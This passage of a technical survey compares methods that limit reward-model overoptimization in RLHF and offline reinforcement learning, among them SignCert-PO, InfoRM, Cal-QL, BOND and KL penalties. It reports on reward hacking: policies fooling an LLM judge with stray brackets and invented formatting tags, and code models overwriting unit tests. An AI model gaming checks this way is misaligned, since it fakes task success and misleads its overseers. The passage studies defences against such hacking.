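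A reward model usually turns an answer into a list of features h and multiplies them by a list of weights. If h̄ is the group's average feature list and A is the answer's advantage, the smallest change in those weights that can reverse the sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. An answer whose advantage has a robust sign, with Δ well above ε, keeps most of that advantage. If Δ is below ε, the advantage changes sign. The designer chooses what fraction of each batch falls below ε.

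Suppose a group contains four copies of A, three of B and one of C. A and B have similar features, and C's are far from both. C is then about seven times as far from the group's average as the others are. With ε = 0.055, the method gives:

| Answer | Advantage | Distance from average | Δ | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.138 | 1 | 0.138 | −0.083 |
| B | 0.063 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
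| C | 0.363 | 7 | 0.052 | −0.023 |

Training now makes C less likely, but this result depends on the makeup of the group. With two copies of A and one each of B and C, the average lies closer to C, so C is now only three times as far from the average as A and B are. B's Δ is then about 0.013 and C's is 0.054, so the method would reverse B first.

Ono and colleagues compared their method with four others on summaries and AlpacaFarm instructions. The first used an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement. The second, AdvPO, lowers the reward where a single reward model is uncertain. The third, BSPO, keeps the policy within the range of its earlier behaviour. The fourth was a version of GRPO with a KL penalty. The table shows win rates in per cent at the end of training.

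| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Reward: ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Reward: AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Policy: KL penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
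| Policy: BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| Policy: SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six columns, but the ranking of the methods does not closely follow where they place caution. AdvPO beat the KL penalty in five columns, though by only 0.1 points in one. The ensemble lost to the KL penalty on every summarization model but beat it on both instruction tasks. On Pythia 1B, the ensemble finished below the starting model, and larger reward models did not help.

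Another way to correct the reward is to retrain the reward model periodically so that it stays accurate on the policy's current answers. With the KL penalty still in place, this did almost as well as SignCert-PO on Pythia 1B, reaching a win rate of 57.6 per cent in a single run.

Much of SignCert-PO's gain came from discounting answers whose scores were close to the group's average. A version that used the size of the advantage but not the features scored 54.3 per cent on Pythia 1B. The method also needs a large enough KL penalty, since performance collapsed when β was 0.001.

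### Restricting a robot's actions

Experiments with simulated robots also tested caution in value estimates. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) used the true reward to generate a million preferences between short recordings, then fitted one reward model that several methods shared.

Their own method, PRC, trains a policy to imitate the recorded behaviour, then allows only actions within a fixed distance of the action that policy would choose. It applies no penalty within that range. This resembles Goo and Niekum's proposal to rule out rare actions and leave the rest alone. The table shows total scores across nine D4RL datasets.

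| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 439.0 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | 521.3 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 530.2 |
| Learned reward, cautious values (IQL) | 587.4 |
| Learned reward, restricted actions (PRC) | 669.6 |
| True reward, cautious values (IQL) | 730.5 |

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values without evaluating actions outside the data, beat the KL penalty on seven of the nine datasets. PRC also beat the KL penalty on seven, but lost on two sets of recordings from the hopping robot, by 71 to 73.5 and 47 to 53.1. Scores varied too much between runs for either of those two differences to be convincing.

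However, the gap between PRC and IQL doesn't show that restricting actions is better than caution in value estimates. PRC trained in the simulator, where it could try new actions and learn from the results, while IQL learned only from recordings.

### Biases in the preference data

More labels would correct the errors in those experiments, but human preferences can also contain consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

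Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to filter out features like length while training the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each pair of answers X into a representation S, which it uses to predict the rater's preference Y. Training maximizes

I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term keeps information that predicts preferences, and the second discards other details. This design is called an *information bottleneck*.

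InfoRM can also supply a penalty for unusual answers. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the starting model's answers in the compressed representation. The penalty on an answer with representation s is a multiple of

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This distance accounts for how much ordinary answers vary. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction where their standard deviation is 0.1, but only as 0.5 where it is 1. Miao and colleagues present the penalty as an alternative to constraining the probability of each token. It also puts caution in the reward, because they subtract it from each answer's score.

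They trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on requests for help and on prompts that test for harmful answers. GPT-4 compared the responses. The table shows the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points, for InfoRM without the distance penalty against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and against an ensemble that used its lowest score.

| Language model | Helpful prompts, against KL | Helpful prompts, against ensemble | Harmful-request prompts, against KL | Harmful-request prompts, against ensemble |
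|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.5 | 26.3 | 6.5 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.4 | 39.5 | 4.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4 | 28.6 | −8.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 51.0 | 14.5 | −2.2 | 36.5 |

A smaller number means a stronger opponent. For all four models, the ensemble was the stronger opponent on helpful prompts and the KL penalty on harmful requests. Reward hacking was more common on harmful requests, where overly cautious answers were one typical symptom. The KL penalty therefore seems to have helped most where hacking was severe and held the policy back where it was mild. This comparison is indirect, though, because the ensemble and the KL penalty were never tested against each other.

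A more direct test used InfoRM with either its own distance penalty or a KL penalty. The distance penalty outperformed the KL penalty by 34 to 46 points on helpful prompts but by only 4 to 6 on harmful requests. It also mattered less when hacking was less likely. On harmful requests, InfoRM with the distance penalty led InfoRM alone by 15 to 26 points when training used equal numbers of helpful prompts and harmful requests, but by 9 points when helpful prompts outnumbered harmful requests two to one.

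These results don't show that a bottleneck can remove a bias that all raters share. If raters consistently preferred longer answers, length would predict their preferences, so the bottleneck would keep it. The distance penalty could still help if the policy's answers became much longer than the starting model's, but not if ordinary answers already contained the bias. Policies trained with InfoRM gave shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, which suggests that some of the preference for length came from training the reward model rather than from the raters.

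Correcting one known bias may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Ensembles also miss biases that all their members learn, and PET cannot correct a preference that raters consistently express.

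### Checkers that a model can fool

Automatic checkers bring a different risk, because a model can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. The gradient regularization experiments tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, fixed rules compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a small language model was given the correct answer and scored each solution for correctness. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows true accuracy in per cent.

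| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the policies learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell almost to zero. A KL penalty prevented that collapse, but it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy when fixed rules checked the answers. Gradient regularization did best in every column.

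The fixed rules also allowed a milder form of hacking. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and perfect formatting earned 3, so a wrong answer in the right format could earn more than half of the available reward. Without regularization, the smaller policy concentrated on formatting at the expense of accuracy. Giving correctness more weight in the reward could also fix this, but the researchers did not test that.

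Training the smaller policy with gradient regularization and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge gave about the same accuracy as training it without regularization and with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes, so adding caution to the policy and making the reward more accurate were about equally good uses of computing time.

Tampering with tests is harder to prevent. If a model solves a difficult programming problem honestly in 0.01 per cent of attempts and tricks the tests in 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent of its passing answers are tricks. The KL-regularized optimum preserves that proportion, and best-of-N picks a passing answer at random, so the figure stays at 91 per cent whatever the value of β or N. The figure was only 1 per cent in the earlier programming example because the model solved that task honestly far more often, so the danger is greatest on problems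 that the model can rarely solve.

Some of the other remedies do not apply to unit tests. SignCert-PO needs a reward model's features, and Miao and colleagues' penalty needs InfoRM's compressed representation. Gradient regularization applies, but the researchers warn that it could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. They did not see this happen, but tampering might create such a region. A program that overwrites its tests passes regardless of the rest of its code, so small changes to that code would not lower its reward. A designer would have more reason to rely on changes to the checker, such as hidden tests that the program cannot reach.

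### How evenly the researchers tuned the methods

A cautious method can look weak only because researchers chose a poor setting for it. The KL penalty is the usual baseline, and some researchers put much more effort into tuning it than others.

| Comparison | Search for the KL penalty | Search for the rival method | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization, AlpacaFarm | Five strengths for the two smaller models, two for the largest | Three strengths for the smaller models, one for the largest | Fair, or slightly favours KL |
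| Gradient regularization, GSM8K | One strength | One strength, two learning rates | Favours gradient regularization |
| SignCert-PO, smaller models | Six strengths, none between 0.01 and 0.1 | Six thresholds | May favour SignCert-PO |
| SignCert-PO, larger models | One strength per model | Six thresholds | Favours SignCert-PO |
| InfoRM | None given in the main text | None given in the main text | Unclear |
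| PRC | None described | None described | Unclear |

The gap in Ono and colleagues' search matters because the gradient regularization paper, which shares three authors with SignCert-PO, found good settings there. It tested KL strengths from 0.03 to 0.08 for Pythia 1B on the same summarization task, with the same gold reward model, and reached a win rate of 62.2 per cent. That is slightly higher than SignCert-PO's 60.0 and far above the 21.0 that Ono and colleagues report for the KL penalty. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the first used about 278,000 preference pairs and the second about 116,000.

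The results also depend on when performance is measured. Ono and colleagues' main results come from the end of training. At its best point during training, the KL-regularized policy reached 55.8 per cent, compared with 62.1 for SignCert-PO, so an ideal stopping rule would have cut SignCert-PO's lead from 39 points to about 6. A designer would need some measure of true reward to stop at that point. Xu, Suresh and colleagues report the best policy from each run, which hides any later decline.

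The AlpacaFarm comparison is therefore the best evidence that another form of caution in the policy can beat a KL penalty. None of the experiments gives similarly strong evidence on whether to put caution in rewards, values, policies or decoding.

### A test with planted errors

Researchers could settle more of the question by planting known errors in the reward. They would start with one language model and one gold reward model, and then build four proxies:

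- an accurate reward model trained on plentiful gold labels
- a reward model trained on only a few of those labels
- a reward model trained on plentiful labels that consistently favour longer answers
- a set of programming tests that the model can overwrite

The accurate proxy would show how much each method reduces performance when there is little to protect against. For every proxy, the researchers would compare an ensemble penalty in the reward, a pessimistic critic, several penalties on the policy, and best-of-N with and without a novelty penalty. They would use tasks with several steps so that a critic can bootstrap from value estimates of later states.

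The researchers would try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using the same small set of true scores. They would then compare the methods' true rewards at equal proxy reward, at the end of training, and at each method's best point.

If the ensemble penalty did best only when labels were scarce, designers would need to identify the likely error before choosing a placement. If one method did well on all three flawed proxies and lost little on the accurate one, it would be a good default. If every method failed on the tests that the model can overwrite, designers would do better to work on securing the tests.

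## What happens when caution is combined across stages

Developers rarely apply caution in only one place. A language model may first learn from preference data under a KL penalty, then train against an ensemble of reward models, and finally answer users with best-of-N sampling. Each stage starts from the previous stage's output, so early caution can make later stages safer or create more problems to fix later.

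### A conservative start before online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues found in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) that policies that began closer to well-supported behaviour exploited a reward model more in later training, though they might be expected to exploit it less. They trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β holds the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version online against an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured its true performance by its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured hacking damage by adding up the gap between proxy and true performance over online training.

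| β in DPO | Hacking damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative start led to nearly five times as much damage as the least conservative one. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, so its answers cluster in a narrow region. They suggest that the reward models' scores differ more for answers in that region, and that online training exploits these differences.

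The paper's measurements support this chain only in part. Entropy after DPO was almost the same for all three models, at 0.81 to 0.82. Disagreement rose mostly between the two lower values of β, while damage rose mostly between the two higher ones. According to the paper's proof, entropy also never falls as β rises, which is the reverse of the chain's first step. But the proof omits the reference policy's probabilities, and when they are included, entropy can rise or fall as β rises. In the three-answer example, the KL-regularized policy has an entropy of 0.31 at β = 0.05, 0.93 at β = 0.1 and 0.75 at β = 1.

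The perfect rank correlation between β and damage is weak evidence, because with only three values of β it would occur by chance one time in six. *Pessimism's Paradox* also fits a power law to the three points and recommends a β of about 1.08, where the fitted damage is one and a half times its value at the lowest β. The curve has three adjustable constants, so it passes through the three points exactly, as the paper acknowledges. The strength of the online KL penalty also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. The result is a good reason to test conservative starting points before relying on them, but it doesn't establish that they are generally harmful.

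There is better evidence that a narrow policy learns less in later training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model on example solutions for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version with GRPO on three random seeds, using unit tests as the reward. Before GRPO, longer fine-tuning raised pass@1 from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent but cut entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. The best pass@10 during GRPO was 80.6 per cent after the shortest fine-tuning and 48.1 per cent after the longest.

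The proposed explanation is that a narrow policy gives GRPO too little to compare. When the success rate is 8.3 per cent or lower, at least half of all groups of eight answers contain only wrong ones. In one run, the longest-tuned model fell to 2 per cent, where about 85 per cent of groups would be entirely wrong. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO didn't fix the problem. A larger model from another family solved at least 35 per cent of problems from the start and showed no such reversal.

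The size of the effect is less certain. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 samples per problem after training, pass@10 was 59.7 per cent for the shortest fine-tuning and 55.3 per cent for the longest, a much smaller gap. Their experiment also concerns lost learning rather than reward hacking, and fine-tuning for too long differs from choosing a high β.

### Value estimates that start too low

Robotics researchers have traced more clearly how early caution can harm later learning. CQL lowers the Q-values of actions missing from its data, sometimes far below the return of any real policy. When the robot then learns online, mediocre actions yield higher returns than these estimates predict, so they look like improvements.

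Suppose action B is worth 0.7, but CQL has lowered its estimate to 0.2 and the estimates for all other actions to below 0.2. The robot then tries an action worth 0.3 and raises that action's estimate to 0.3. The policy now prefers this action to B, so the robot performs worse until it happens to try B again.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, call this *unlearning*. Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning, sets a floor under the pessimism by changing CQL's extra loss term to

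α · ( E[ max(Q(s, a), V_data(s)) ] − E[ Q(s, a) ] )

The first average is over the learned policy's actions, and the second is over the recorded actions. V_data(s) is the average return, starting from state s, of the policy that collected the data. Nakamoto and colleagues estimate it from recorded returns, so it contains no bootstrapping error. Once an action's estimate falls below V_data, the first average stops lowering it. In the example, the policy that collected the data earns 0.573, so the penalty stops lowering B's estimate at that value, and an action worth 0.3 no longer looks better than B.

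They tested the method on 11 tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand. The table shows average scores out of 100 and the average shortfall during online learning, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Method | Score before online learning | Score after | Shortfall during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then no pessimism online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
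| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks. On the task of turning a pen with a robotic hand, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 during online learning, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL's floor on value estimates helped most when the data was narrow. On a varied maze dataset, CQL's estimates were already above the floor almost everywhere, and the two methods performed about the same.

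Leaving out pessimism is risky, as the third row shows. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) compared pessimistic and ordinary Q-functions as starting points for the same policy. The two Q-functions worked equally well when trained on data from random behaviour, which covers many actions. But when the data came from more selective policies, starting with the ordinary Q-function made the good initial policy worse, and the policy's average return fell to zero at one point.

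Pessimism can hinder learning once training moves from recorded data to live interaction. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* that even Cal-QL struggled when it stopped training on the old recordings. Its value updates used the low estimates for unfamiliar actions as targets, which spread those estimates to newly visited states. Their method collects 5,000 warm-up steps with the pretrained policy frozen, then switches to an ordinary online algorithm. On a real robot arm inserting pegs into holes, this raised the success rate from 13 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes. In simulation, Cal-QL learned much more slowly after the same warm-up.

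Long offline training, like low value estimates, can slow later online learning. In *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained policies offline for 250,000 to 2 million steps. The policies had similar scores when online learning began, but those trained offline for longer then improved less. Their networks also had fewer active units, which the researchers take as a sign that the networks had become less able to change. Copying the policy into a fresh network before online learning raised Cal-QL's total score on 16 tasks from 831 to 1,000. Some of the slow learning that researchers attribute to pessimism may therefore come from training offline for too long.

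The best way to preserve earlier learning also depends on how well that learning went. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) predict that a system should stay near its pretrained policy if that policy outperforms the recorded data, and should keep training on the data if the policy does worse. These predictions were correct in 43 of the 55 settings where either the policy or the data was clearly better. Where the two were about equal, they predicted that the choice would make little difference, but this was correct in only two of eight settings.

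### Training a model on selected answers

A developer can also move caution from decoding into the weights through *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The model generates N answers to each prompt, a selector keeps the best one, and the model is trained to imitate it. If training succeeds, the model needs only one generation per request instead of N, and its answers no longer need reward scores.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to match the distribution of best-of-N answers. The paper shows that best-of-N gives the same probabilities as a KL-regularized policy with β = 1/(N − 1), if the reward for an answer is roughly the logarithm of the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than it. For N = 16, β is 0.067.

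Imitating the selected answers minimizes the forward KL divergence, which pushes the model to cover everything the selector returns. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence concentrates the model on the selector's most likely answers and can reduce variety. BOND's practical version minimizes an equal mix of the two. It repeatedly trains the model to imitate the better of two samples from an *anchor*, a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly updated average of the model's weights. Each training step needs three samples per prompt. Google DeepMind used this method to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

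The repetition makes selection much stronger. Best-of-2 applied to a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, and each further round doubles N. With perfect imitation, the three-answer example gives:

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | P(C) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.647 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.596 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.47 | 0.368 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.92 | 0.053 |

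Like reference resets, a moving anchor lets the model drift further from its starting point with each round. Sessa and colleagues report that their method reached a higher reward than standard reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. But they measured reward with the reward model used in training, so the comparison doesn't show which method leads to less reward hacking.

Training also makes the selector's mistakes hard to undo. Suppose an audit corrects C's score to 0 after four rounds. The original model with a best-of-16 selector would earn 0.700 from the next request onward, but the trained model keeps answering C 15 per cent of the time until someone retrains it. A developer could reduce the risk by training the model to imitate a more cautious selector, such as a quantilizer.

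Mistakes in a policy's weights can persist even when the reward model improves. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting new preferences, retraining the reward model and training the policy with PPO. A larger reward model supplied the preferences instead of human raters. Overoptimization generally decreased over the rounds, but policies that continued from earlier weights often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable but limited how far optimization could go.

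Imitating selected answers can also leave too little variety for later training to work well, even when all the selected answers are correct. *POPE* (2026) gave a model the opening of an expert solution to each hard problem, then fine-tuned it on the correct completions. The model's entropy collapsed and stayed low during reinforcement learning, and it solved fewer hard problems than a model trained without this fine-tuning.

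### Adding a count penalty to a KL penalty

Two forms of caution can also act on the same decision. In the three-answer example, the count penalty lowers each score by 0.5/√n, and the KL penalty has β = 0.1. With the count penalty alone, the system always gives the answer with the highest corrected score.

The first row of the table is the original example. In the second row, raters have mistakenly given C fifty top scores. In the third, C has its single label again, and D, another worthless answer, has fifty mistaken top scores. D's reference probability of 0.001 is taken from B's. In the last row, C has one label and raters consistently give A 0.9 instead of 0.5.

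| Errors in the proxy | Count penalty alone | KL penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, one label | 0.700 | 0.467 | 0.657 |
| C, fifty labels | 0 | 0.467 | 0.454 |
| C, one label; D, fifty labels | 0 | 0.453 | 0.628 |
| C, one label; A overrated | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.514 |

In the original example, adding the KL penalty to the count penalty makes the result worse by 0.043. The count penalty already ranks B first, but the KL penalty keeps the policy close enough to the reference that it still answers A 19 per cent of the time. In the second row, only the KL penalty limits how often the policy answers C, and the count penalty makes the result slightly worse because it lowers B's score more than C's.

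The combination works best in the third row, where each penalty restrains a different error. The count penalty restrains the error in C because C has only one label, and the KL penalty restrains the error in D because the reference policy almost never produces D. Together they reach 0.628, more than the KL penalty alone can reach at any strength. Neither penalty restrains the error in A, a common answer with many labels, and all three results in the last row are below the reference policy's 0.573.

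Experiments with language models give mixed results on whether a KL penalty helps when the reward model is already cautious. With PET's pessimistic reward model, adding the penalty lowered the win rate on summaries, which supports the claim in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* that a sufficiently pessimistic reward makes the penalty unnecessary. Coste and colleagues, however, still needed a small KL penalty alongside their cautious ensembles. The ensembles outperformed a single reward model most clearly when the penalty was small, which suggests that a strong penalty was already preventing some of the same errors.

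*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that penalizing disagreement among reward models eliminated overoptimization on a summarization task and improved the true reward. But the paper warns that the penalty may discourage unfamiliar outputs, even good ones. A KL penalty discourages many of the same outputs, so a designer who combines the two may need to weaken both.

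Some combinations of this kind have proofs, including KL-PCB and the method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which applies a KL penalty to the lowest reward implied by any ensemble member. Eisenstein and colleagues also found in experiments that KL penalties complement better reward models, giving higher reward at the same divergence.

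Two penalties duplicate each other when they respond to the same weakness, such as limited data on rare answers. The second is then mainly a backup in case the first fails, and it can usually be weaker. Two penalties cover different errors when one can detect a mistake that the other misses, as with C and D. For an error like the one in A, adding an independent check of quality would help more than adding a third penalty based on rarity or disagreement.
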